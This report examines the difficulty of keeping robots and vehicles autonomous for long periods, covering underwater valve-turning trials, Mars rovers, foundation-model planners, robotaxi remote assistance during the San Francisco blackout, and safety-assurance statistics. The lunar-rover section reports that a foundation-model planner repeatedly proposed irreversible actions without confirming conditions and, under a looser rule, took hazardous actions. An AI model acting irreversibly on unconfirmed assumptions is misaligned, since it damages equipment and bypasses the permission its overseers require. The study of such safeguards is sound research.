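Palomeras and colleagues tested the whole system on the Girona 500, an underwater vehicle that weighs under 200 kg. The test tank was 16 metres long, 8 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and contained a mock-up panel with four valves. Two powerful thrusters beside the panel could create currents. The vehicle used its own batteries and computers, although a cable connected it to a base station for monitoring and safety.

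The first tests covered only the learned skill. In still water, the vehicle turned the valve in 13 of 16 attempts (81%). In a current, the success rate fell to 69%, mostly because the water turned the vehicle just before it gripped the handle.

If attempts succeeded or failed independently, one retry would raise these rates to about 96% and 90%. But repeated attempts can all fail for the same reason, such as a jammed valve or a badly calibrated arm.

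The main experiment lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes. The vehicle had to set the valves in 16 configurations, with a new request every 10 minutes and up to 15 minutes for each. It knew four places where the panel might be. The team made the work harder in several ways:

- They jammed one valve before the start, and later freed it and jammed another.
- They moved the panel three times.
- They ran a weak current for half of the experiment, and a stronger one during the sixth configuration.

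| Result | Configurations |
|---|---|
| The vehicle set the valves correctly | 10 |
| A valve had jammed, and the vehicle reported it | 2 |
| The vehicle ran out of time and gave up | 2 |
| The vehicle reported success, but the valves were at the wrong angle | 2 |

The vehicle tried to turn a valve 33 times and succeeded in 72% of its attempts. It succeeded in 10 of 16 configurations, which slightly understates its performance because nobody could have turned the two jammed valves. It also handled four of its six failures properly, by giving up and reporting the right reason.

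Two of the vehicle's 12 reported successes were false, because its vision software got the angle of the valve handles wrong. On a real oil field, a false success could be worse than a valve reported as stuck, because the vehicle would not try again and an operator reading its report would have no reason to check.

The vehicle also needed help once. After the team moved the panel a second time, the vehicle's estimate of its position drifted while it searched, and it could not detect the panel from any of the known locations. The planner started another search, and the team nudged the panel into view, which nobody would have been there to do at sea.

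Palomeras and colleagues identified the arm as the least mature part. It was slow, had a short reach and needed regular recalibration because it could not measure its joint angles absolutely. They found few alternatives on the market and predicted that arms would remain the "Achilles heel" of such vehicles until better ones appeared. They also reported that the tank's concrete walls could disturb the compass and the sonar that measures speed, so navigation might be easier in open water. They believed theirs was the first demonstration of a free-floating vehicle doing this kind of work for a few hours, though it was much shorter than the project's target of at least 12 hours.

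### Making the energy last

Speed has a large effect on how far a vehicle can travel on one battery. The power needed to push it through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, while its computers and sensors draw power however fast it goes. If H is the power for the electronics, v is the speed and k depends on the vehicle's shape and propulsion, the energy used per metre is:

E = H/v + k·v²

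A fast underwater vehicle uses most of its energy to push water aside, while a very slow one uses most of it to run its electronics, because each metre takes longer. If the electronics use power H and propulsion at speed v uses power kv³, the energy per metre is lowest when v³ = H/2k. For a vehicle whose electronics use 20 watts and which needs another 40 watts to travel at 1 metre per second, that speed is about 0.63 metres per second. A 6 kilowatt-hour battery would then last 200 hours and carry the vehicle about 450 kilometres.

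| Speed (metres per second) | Total power (watts) | Endurance (hours) | Range (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 | 100 | 360 |
| 0.63 | 30 | 200 | 454 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 285 | 307 |

If engineers halved the power for the electronics to 10 watts, the best speed would fall to 0.5 metres per second and the range would rise to 720 km. Every extra sensor and computer that helps the vehicle detect failures uses power and so shortens its mission. The vehicle also has to keep enough charge to reach a safe place, and more if it will face a current on the way back.

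### Keeping track of position in a changing world

Satellite navigation does not work under water, so a submerged vehicle estimates its position from its speed and heading. Small errors accumulate. A constant speed error of 1 centimetre per second puts the estimate 36 metres out after an hour and 864 metres after a day. The vehicle can correct its estimate by surfacing for a satellite fix or by recognising a landmark.

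The Girona 500 used the valve panel as its landmark. Its software combined the panel's position in the camera image with the vehicle's other measurements to estimate the positions of the vehicle and the panel together, a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The estimate did not drift while the panel was in view.

The vehicle had difficulty when the panel was not where it expected. Either the panel had moved or the vehicle had misjudged its position, and the two cases look the same through the camera. Lane and colleagues recognised this early in the project, when they discussed whether a vehicle should update its map after a conflicting measurement. In the tank, the vehicle treated any mismatch as a move, deleted the panel's old position and searched again. This was a cautious choice in a small tank, where a large sudden correction could have led to a collision. Over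 a month at sea, a vehicle that deletes good landmarks whenever its position estimate drifts could end up with no reliable map.

On land, landmarks can change with the seasons. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*, Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues (2025) found that a plot they surveyed in October was inaccessible the following June because of dense bushes and undergrowth about a metre high. They also tested whether a robot could find its position on an older map of a forest, made by a person wearing a backpack laser scanner. The software matched only 13% to 36% of the robot's scans to the map, partly because it rejected any match that failed strict checks. That was usually enough, since the robot moved only 1 to 2 metres between matches on average. In the longest gap, it had to rely on its own motion estimate for 28 metres.

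### Reaching safety when recovery fails

A persistent vehicle can't recover from every failure, so it still needs a minimal-risk condition. For spacecraft, this is generally a safe hold. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that space robots have so far run procedures that engineers checked before launch. When such a robot meets a fault that those procedures don't cover, it stops and waits for instructions from Earth.

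A safe hold can keep a robot from making a problem worse, but it cannot undo it. In 2009, the Mars rover Spirit broke through a surface crust and sank into the soil beneath. Engineers on Earth sent commands for months to try to free it, but it never drove again.

Even stopping safely is difficult under an ice shelf, because a vehicle that fails there may have to travel many kilometres before it can surface, using whatever equipment still works. In 2022, the University of Gothenburg's underwater vehicle Ran travelled more than 1,000 km beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in Antarctica over 27 days. When researchers sent it back under the ice in January 2024, it did not return, and they never found out why.

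### How long do vehicles run unaided?

Several vehicles have stayed out for months, but most endurance records measure how long the vehicle went without anyone physically handling it. People usually stayed in contact with the vehicle during that time and changed its instructions, so the voyage could be much longer than the mean time between interventions.

| Vehicle | Duration or distance | What people still did |
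|---|---|---|
| Scarlet Knight, an underwater glider (2009) | 221 days and about 7,400 km across the Atlantic | Sent new courses by satellite when it surfaced |
| Autosub Long Range, a propeller-driven underwater vehicle (2024) | 55 days and over 2,000 km | Planned the mission and could contact it by satellite at the surface |
| Saildrone, a wind-powered surface vehicle (2019) | 196 days and about 22,000 km around Antarctica | Set its waypoints and monitored it from shore |
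| Mayflower Autonomous Ship (2022) | About 40 days from England to Canada | Monitored it from shore and repaired it during a stop in the Azores |
| Perseverance, a Mars rover | 700 metres of driving without human review | Chose its destinations, planned its drives and checked the results |
| Forest-survey robot (2023–2024) | About two and a half minutes between interventions, on average | Watched it and took control when it got stuck |

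Gliders last so long because they use very little power. A glider normally travels without a propeller. It changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn part of that movement into slow forward motion. Its task is also easy compared with those in PANDORA, since it measures the water around it and rarely needs to approach or touch anything.

Even so, gliders often fail. Rutgers University lost the glider it sent to cross the Atlantic the year before Scarlet Knight. *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design* (Brito, Smeed and Griffiths, 2014) analysed 205 missions by European laboratories and estimated that a deep-water glider had about a 50% chance of lasting 90 days without ending its mission early. In the simple reliability model, that corresponds to an average of about 130 days between such failures. Many of the gliders whose missions ended early were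 recovered. Scarlet Knight's 221 days was therefore exceptional.

The Mayflower's problems were mechanical and electrical. On its first attempt to cross the Atlantic, in 2021, part of the generator's exhaust broke and the ship turned back after a few days. In 2022, it diverted to the Azores for generator repairs, and the team redirected it from the United States to Halifax, Canada, after a further electrical fault. Better navigation software would not have fixed any of these faults. A crew can mend a broken pipe, but a crewless ship needs a spare system it can switch to, or equipment that rarely breaks.

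Rovers have worked on Mars for years, but with frequent instructions from Earth. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) describes the rover's first Martian year, nearly two Earth years. Perseverance's navigation software assessed the terrain for 88% of the 17.7 km the rover drove. The rover drove at most 699.9 metres before people reviewed its progress. It thus does most of its own local driving, while people decide where it should go and deal with serious problems. This is closer to shared autonomy with long gaps between instructions than to persistent autonomy.

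The forest robots provide the most detailed record of human help. Mattamala and colleagues sent a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg on 16 missions in Finland, Britain and Switzerland. It planned its own route through an area an operator had marked out, while a safety operator watched. The missions lasted about 2.8 hours in total and covered 4.1 km, with 67 interventions, or roughly one every two and a half minutes or every 60 metres.

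The team reported a mean time between interventions of 45 to 461 seconds for individual missions. The highest figure is the full length of a mission with no interventions. The surroundings made a large difference. The operator stepped in 23 times in 37 minutes in dense summer undergrowth near Oxford, but only once in 23 minutes during the last three missions in a Swiss forest. A mean time between interventions measured in one place may therefore not apply elsewhere.

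Interventions typically lasted less than 20 seconds, and the operator often had to step in because the robot's software could not find a way around an obstacle or kept trying to reach a point it could not get to. The robot controlled itself for more than 90% of the time. It still needed the operator, because a robot that gets stuck in a bog three minutes into a mission will not finish it if no one is there to free it.

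### What foundation models add

PANDORA's planner could combine only the actions, and respond only to the problems, that its designers had described. Since then, researchers have started to use foundation models, which are large AI models that learn from broad collections of text or images and can do many different tasks. Such a model might suggest a response to a fault that nobody had described in advance.

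In December 2025, the Mars rover Perseverance made two drives along routes that Anthropic's AI model Claude had planned. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), these were the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude used the same images and data that human planners use to produce a series of waypoints, the points at which the rover takes up new instructions. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) reports that the two drives covered 455.9 metres in total.

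Astronomy also writes that the model "planned and executed" the entire route. NASA JPL credits it only with the planning, which was done on Earth before the rover moved. Engineers checked the commands by running them through a digital model of the rover and examining more than 500,000 variables, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drives on Mars, NASA Confirms*. The demonstration could reduce the work of planning a drive, but it did not make the rover better at handling trouble by itself. That ability matters more on Mars because a signal takes about 20 minutes to arrive, as estimated in Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

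Other foundation models run on the robot itself. *WildOS* (Shah, Patel et al., 2026) used one to help a robot search outdoors for an object that a person had named, such as a house. Laser scanners and depth cameras are reliable only within a few metres of the robot, so a robot that relies on them may walk straight towards its goal and end up behind a fence. The model looks for openings and passable ground further away in the camera image. The robot combines this with a map of where it has been, so it does not keep exploring the same dead end. In field tests, it searched more efficiently than systems that used only distance measurements or only images. The operator still gave it a rough location or direction to start with.

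Huang and colleagues tested a foundation model as the planner for a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a Moon base. In one mission, a failed module has shut down a power unit, and the spare listed in the records doesn't work. The only working modules are in live units. Removing a module permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth, which will soon drop below the horizon.

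A model that can propose new repairs can also propose harmful ones, so Huang and colleagues apply a rule before the rover carries out a proposal. If the rover can undo an action, it may act on an assumption, because a mistake only wastes time. If it cannot undo the action, it must first confirm every condition with its sensors or with Earth.

The rule proved necessary. In 58 runs, the model proposed an irreversible action with an unconfirmed condition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The rule blocked all 23 until the rover had confirmed the conditions, and the rover took no hazardous action. The team also ran the model under a looser rule that allowed any action unless a condition was known to be false. In 36 runs under this rule, the rover took eight hazardous actions. In six of them, it tried to deliver cargo to a stand that was already full, and the cargo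 ended up on the ground.

The model was most useful when something unexpected happened. With the stricter rule, the rover completed 20 of 21 runs that involved unforeseen faults or obstacles. Two conventional systems, which followed procedures or models that engineers had written beforehand, completed none of the seven missions of this kind. They stopped and requested a new procedure from Earth. When a conventional system missed a button, it pressed again in the same way, whereas the model moved the rover or folded its arm before trying again.

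Engineers could close much of this gap once they knew about the problem. After they revised the two conventional systems, one completed four of six such missions and the other completed all six. On routine deliveries, the conventional systems took under 8 minutes, while the model took 20 and used about three times as many steps. A designer might therefore use written procedures for routine work and a foundation model only when those procedures fail.

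These simulated runs used a single foundation model and typically lasted less than 20 minutes, so they test recovery from surprises rather than endurance. The safety guarantee also requires correct sensor readings. About 0.7% of readings were wrong in the full simulation. In simpler simulations, the rover took no hazardous action when up to 2% of readings were wrong, but took two in 1,000 trials at 5% and four at 10%. Those trials treated errors as independent, but dust on a camera could make the same reading wrong every time, and repeating the check would not reveal the error.

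The rover handled false success better than the Girona 500. After each action, it could classify the result as confirmed, disproved or unknown, and it did not report a task as complete until it had confirmed the goal. In one run, however, the rover finished its task but could not get a clear enough view to confirm it, so it did not report success.

The most common cause of failure was a dropped item, which happened in five of the 58 runs. The rover's arm could not reach the ground to pick the item up, and neither the model's ability to improvise nor the safety rule could make up for that. The rule allowed the rover to pick up and put down cargo on an assumption because these actions normally counted as reversible. But an action that a robot can usually undo may still go wrong in a way that it cannot undo.

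## How much human help do driverless vehicles still receive?

A driverless taxi can still request help from staff in an operations centre, who respond to its queries, suggest ways around obstacles and deal with the aftermath of crashes. The less often a robotaxi needs this help, the closer it comes to running without people. If it needs help on every trip, it still depends on a remote operator.

Much of the public evidence comes from two inquiries in 2026. US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven companies in February and published their replies in March. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, asked companies about a power cut in San Francisco that had left Waymo's vehicles stopped in traffic.

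### What the remote staff do

Most of the human help that driverless vehicles receive is remote assistance rather than remote driving. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. The staff might answer a lorry's query about an unusual road closure.

In a typical request described in Motional's letter, a robotaxi meets unfamiliar traffic controls near a pick-up point, stops, and sends the operations centre a description of the scene and a proposed plan. An assistant there approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked area. The vehicle then checks its surroundings again and moves only if the way is clear. If the advice does not solve the problem, the vehicle stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

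Assistants at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, do tasks ranging from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. In one example from Waymo's letter, an assistant suggested a route, and the vehicle waited to take it because a cyclist was about to cross its path. A more senior group, the Event Response Team, responds to collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing.

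Tesla's staff can do more, including brief teleoperation. According to Tesla's letter, they can move a vehicle a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination, restart its systems and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take control only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for someone to reach it.

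| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | What the vehicle does if the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway |
| May Mobility | No | Not stated |
| Motional | No | Moves to a safe position or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | No | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not stated |
| Waymo | No, apart from one tool for emergencies | Looks for a place to pull over |
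| Zoox | No | Can pull over by itself |

Waymo's exception to giving only advice is a tool for a vehicle that has stopped in a lane of a high-speed road. A member of the Event Response Team can prompt the vehicle to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training. Even so, the tool makes the contrast with Tesla less absolute, because a person who prompts each movement is doing part of the driving.

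Tesla says in its letter that the automated system is designed to drive safely without remote staff. In a filing to the California regulator, however, Tesla (2026) argued that basing these staff in the United States ensures "reliability for safety-critical interventions". If some interventions are critical to safety, the vehicle sometimes depends on remote staff to drive safely.

### What 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles can tell us

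The most useful staffing figures come from Waymo (2026), which reported that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Those vehicles drove more than 4 million miles (6.4 million km) and provided more than 400,000 rides each week.

That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the assistants as "overseeing" the fleet, but Waymo says they do not watch vehicles. They wait in a shared pool, and the system assigns each request to someone trained to handle it.

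The figures show that Waymo's assistants are not driving the cars. Keeping 70 assistants on duty at all times takes 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars cover about 550 km for each of those hours. By comparison, Vay's trainee remote drivers in Las Vegas covered 22 km per hour of driving.

If all 70 assistants were busy every minute of the week, they would spend an average of about 1.8 minutes on each passenger trip. The real average must be lower, because some assistants need to be free for the company to respond quickly.

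Below that limit, the figures fit a wide range of possibilities, from a fleet in which every ride needs several 20-second answers to one in which only one ride in fifty needs any help. Waymo has not disclosed how often its vehicles request help or how many are driving at once. Its letter describes a typical exchange with an assistant as lasting only seconds but gives no exact figure. If the vehicles average 15 mph including stops, about 1,600 would be on the road at a typical moment, with far more at busy times than in the middle of the night.

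### How many vehicles one person can serve

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles that one person can serve. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work well without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to help it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The 1 in the formula counts the vehicle that the person is helping while the others run without help. If a vehicle runs for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 60, so seventy assistants could serve up to 4,200 vehicles.

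Requests for help arrive irregularly, so some assistants have to be free when several come in together. Fan-out is calculated as if requests never overlapped. Suppose that all 3,000 vehicles are on the road and each requests help once an hour, for one minute on average. They would make 50 requests a minute and keep an average of 50 of the 70 assistants busy. The first two rows of the table use the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. The rates are assumptions, since Waymo's are not public, and one minute is probably longer than its assistants usually need.

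| Requests per vehicle per hour | Assistants needed on average | What happens with 70 on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | About one request in 200 has to wait |
| 1.3 | 65 | More than two in five wait, but the average delay is only about 5 seconds |
| 2 | 100 | About 900 vehicles are waiting at any time, for roughly 13 minutes each |

At twice the original rate, requests come in faster than the assistants can answer them, and the queue at first grows by about 30 vehicles a minute. It levels off only because a waiting vehicle does not send new requests. The same thing happens if requests come in at the original rate but each takes two minutes to answer.

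The service would therefore fail with little warning. Passengers would hardly notice a 30% increase in requests, but a doubling would strand almost a third of the fleet.

The calculation also assumes that any assistant can take any request. At Waymo, assistants can take only the kinds of request they are certified to handle, so a surge of one kind could occupy everyone qualified for it while other assistants sit idle.

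Above all, the formula assumes that vehicles need help at unrelated times. If something causes 800 vehicles in one city to request help at once, and each request takes a minute to handle, the last vehicle will wait more than ten minutes even if all 70 assistants are free at the start.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes a vehicle requests confirmation from a human assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding.

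In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) says that its vehicles had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some vehicles stayed stopped at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports these as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but some vehicles stopped more than once. The vehicle eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the other 63 or so. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

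The number of dark signals does not by itself explain the backlog. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. If the crossings had been spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., there would have been about 11 a minute. Eleven assistants could have kept up even if every crossing had needed a minute of help. The requests probably came close together, took longer than usual or needed assistants with a particular qualification, but Waymo has not released the figures that would show which.

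Stopped vehicles may also have made the queue worse. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant clears a vehicle to proceed while the one in front is still waiting for an answer, the cleared vehicle still cannot move, so staff may need to release vehicles in a particular order. A system that handles each request separately cannot work out that order.

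*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes.

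The agency warns that its records are kept for emergency work rather than research, and that the effects of the stopped vehicles are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The records probably miss some incidents, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. They do show that the surge simultaneously overwhelmed the Waymo staff who answered vehicles and those who answered the emergency services. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

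Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The staffing problem was certainly one of management, but a car waits at a junction for remote staff to answer because its designers chose that behaviour. Waymo's vehicles look for a place to pull over when they lose their connection. During the blackout they stayed connected but answers came late, so many waited in the road instead of reaching a good minimal-risk condition.

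Tesla pointed out to the regulator that its own vehicles completed all their rides that day. Those vehicles had human drivers using a Level 2 system, so the comparison doesn't show how a driverless Tesla would have performed.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had introduced an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so its managers can respond sooner. It could also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives vehicles there more reason to treat a dark signal as a power cut and should reduce how often they ask for confirmation. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March, the company described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

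Fewer confirmation requests mean a longer neglect time, so the same staff can serve more vehicles. But each confirmation was also a safety check. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. This change is reasonable if its vehicles handle dark signals correctly without help. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do, although Waymo does not say how many an assistant had confirmed.

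The changes are better suited to another blackout than to an earthquake, which could bring down buildings, close roads and disrupt the mobile network all at once. Marking a blackout on the map would solve only some of these problems. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. The San Francisco agencies want companies to write emergency plans, test them in joint exercises and update them as their fleets grow.

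Zoox's letter says the company tracks how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move work to another centre. Limiting the fleet to what the staff can support works whatever the cause of a surge in requests for help, but it takes time. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager told the hearing that the company did not pause service at once during the blackout because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations.

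Waymo could also add staff. At the hearing, its representatives would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to vehicles in operation or say when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster.

### Does remote help mean the vehicles are not autonomous?

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that vehicles rely heavily on people if staff often help them through difficult situations, even if nobody steers them remotely. In response to the blackout, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, argued more narrowly that government should regulate remote operation.

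The companies reply that occasional advice is compatible with autonomy because the vehicle does all the driving and can reject a suggestion. Waymo adds in its letter that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the vehicle drives. Waymo says its vehicles often request help when they could proceed confidently without it, and that they resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before anyone answers.

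If that is right, a raw count of requests would exaggerate how much the vehicles need people. The answer would still matter in a minority of requests, and Waymo does not say how large that minority is. Motional reports in its letter that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. This shows progress with one kind of problem, but Motional also does not say whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

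The claim that a vehicle will reject bad advice is also not always true. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A vehicle can reject advice that would send it into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist, but it is much less able to correct a wrong answer about what a sign or signal means, because it requested help to find that out.

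The companies and their critics are both partly right, because they use "autonomous" to mean different things. The companies mean that the machine controls the vehicle's motion, and the distance Waymo's vehicles cover per hour of assistance is strong evidence that it does. To the critics, the word means that the machine can manage without people, and the blackout is good evidence that Waymo's fleet could not always do so in December 2025.

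The mode can also change during a trip. A robotaxi drives itself along most streets, but it may stop at an unlit traffic light until someone confirms that it can cross. During that wait, the vehicle is in shared autonomy because a person is making part of the decision. A vehicle that relies on people to free it when it gets stuck is never in persistent autonomy.

### The figures that would settle the question

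A handful of numbers would show how much robotaxis depend on their remote staff:

- how often vehicles ask for help per 1,000 miles, and how often the answer changes what the vehicle does
- how many seconds a request takes to handle on average, and how long the slowest 1% wait
- how many vehicles are on the road for each assistant at the busiest time
- how often a vehicle that gets no answer parks safely, and how often it stops in traffic
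- how often a vehicle acts on a wrong answer

The fourth, what a vehicle does when nobody answers its request for help, matters most for safety. A fleet that requests help every few miles but parks safely when nobody answers is expensive to run, and its passengers may arrive late. If vehicles request help only once a week but stop in the middle of a junction when nobody answers, the fleet could look excellent until a blackout makes every vehicle request help at once.

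When Markey's office published its findings on 31 March 2026, none of the seven companies had disclosed how often its staff help the vehicles. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility wrote that such numbers could mislead because companies measure them differently. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Tesla did not address the question in its published reply.

Companies have released some related figures. Several gave Markey's office their network delays, which matter less for remote assistance than for remote driving because the vehicle keeps control while it waits. Waymo also released its count of stops during the blackout, which it had refused to give at a hearing on 9 January. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative said at the hearing that stalled vehicles had obstructed emergency vehicles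 in a "small number of instances".

California's regulator already collects some of the remaining data. Robotaxi companies report stoppages to it every quarter. Its rules define a stoppage as a stop of two minutes or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo claims that its stoppage data is confidential. SFMTA has asked the regulator to reject such claims so that cities can find out where vehicles stop and for how long.

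## Why is persistent autonomy harder to assure?

A robotaxi that gets stuck can wait for someone to free it. Before anyone leaves a vehicle alone for a month, its builders need good evidence that it will stay safe with nobody to call on. The claim that such evidence is harder to get for persistent autonomy than for the other two modes depends on an argument in five steps:

1. Nobody is watching who could catch the vehicle's errors.
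2. Designers cannot list in advance everything the vehicle will meet.
3. Dangerous failures are too rare to measure quickly.
4. Learning and software updates weaken earlier evidence.
5. Hidden faults build up during long missions.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 also apply to many vehicles that have an operator. They support the claim only if an operator makes those difficulties easier to handle, so the argument depends largely on step 1.

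### What an operator is worth as a safeguard

Suppose a machine makes dangerous errors at a rate r, and the operator catches a fraction c of them before they do harm. Then:

accident rate = r·(1 − c)

If the machine makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the operator catches 99% of them, there is one accident every million miles. Without the operator, the machine has to make 100 times fewer dangerous errors, or one every million miles, to keep the accident rate the same.

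| Share of dangerous errors the operator catches | How much better the machine must be without the operator |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times |

The 99% is an assumption, and real supervisors may do far worse. In NHTSA's test-track experiment, only 26 of 49 distracted people responded on their own to a lane drift that came with no alert. A machine would need to fail only about half as often to make up for losing supervisors like these.

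Operators can also cause accidents, for example by jerking the wheel when the car was about to pass safely. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of American workshops, warns that coordination between a system and its operator can add new sources of dangerous failures. If the operator in the example causes one accident every million miles, the total with an operator is two, and the machine needs to be 50 times better rather than 100. The first step therefore holds only if the operator catches many errors and causes few.

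### Surroundings that nobody can list

Topcu and colleagues also found that autonomous systems work in surroundings that lack clear boundaries, change over time (sometimes abruptly), and may contain people who mean harm.

A simple model shows why testing does not solve this. Suppose a city has 10,000 kinds of surprise, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way down a street, and a car meets each kind once every 100 million miles on average. The car then meets some surprise about every 10,000 miles. After 100 million miles of testing, about 37% of the kinds will still be new to the fleet, so it will meet a new kind roughly every 27,000 miles.

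A car with a driver meets the same surprises, but its designers do not have to prepare the driver for each one, because someone who has never seen a mattress on a motorway still knows to avoid it. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe the Manchester workshop for regulators, where participants discussing a robot that inspects railway lines noted that systems with a human operator often deal better with uncontrolled factors such as trespassers.

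Where a vehicle operates affects how serious this step is more than its control mode does. A taxi in a city centre encounters something unusual every day, while there is little of any kind for a vehicle to meet a kilometre down in the open ocean.

### Dangerous failures are rare

Suppose a vehicle causes deaths at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−rn). If that chance is only 5%, a vehicle this dangerous would seldom get so far with a clean record. A clean record therefore gives 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than r. The distance required is:

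e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

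A clean record over that distance would show only that the vehicle is probably no worse than the average human driver. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that, to measure its death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive far enough to record about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. The same formulas apply to injuries and crashes.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event, to show the vehicle is no worse | Miles to measure a similar rate to within 20% |
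|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

The same 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure "just silly" because a fleet could be much larger. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and 275 million miles in under six months.

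A large fleet gathers evidence quickly, but the public shares the road with 100,000 cars before anyone has shown that they are safe. Most persistent vehicles are also unlikely to operate in large fleets. Showing with 95% confidence that no more than one month-long mission in 1,000 ends in a dangerous failure would take about 3,000 missions without such a failure. Ten vehicles that each complete 12 missions a year would need 25 years to do this.

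### Evidence from before the road tests

Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, defended the RAND conclusion in the same exchange, but pointed out that the calculation leaves out everything except distance. Nobody would put a vehicle on the road without already having grounds for confidence in it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which Strigini co-wrote, takes those grounds into account.

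Their method starts from the engineers' confidence, θ, that the vehicle already meets a strict goal, ε. It then makes the most pessimistic assumptions that fit this starting point. To claim with confidence C that the death rate is below p, the vehicle has to drive the following distance without a death:

n = ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

Take p as the human death rate, ε as a rate 100 times lower, and C as 95%.

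| Confidence in the goal before road tests | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

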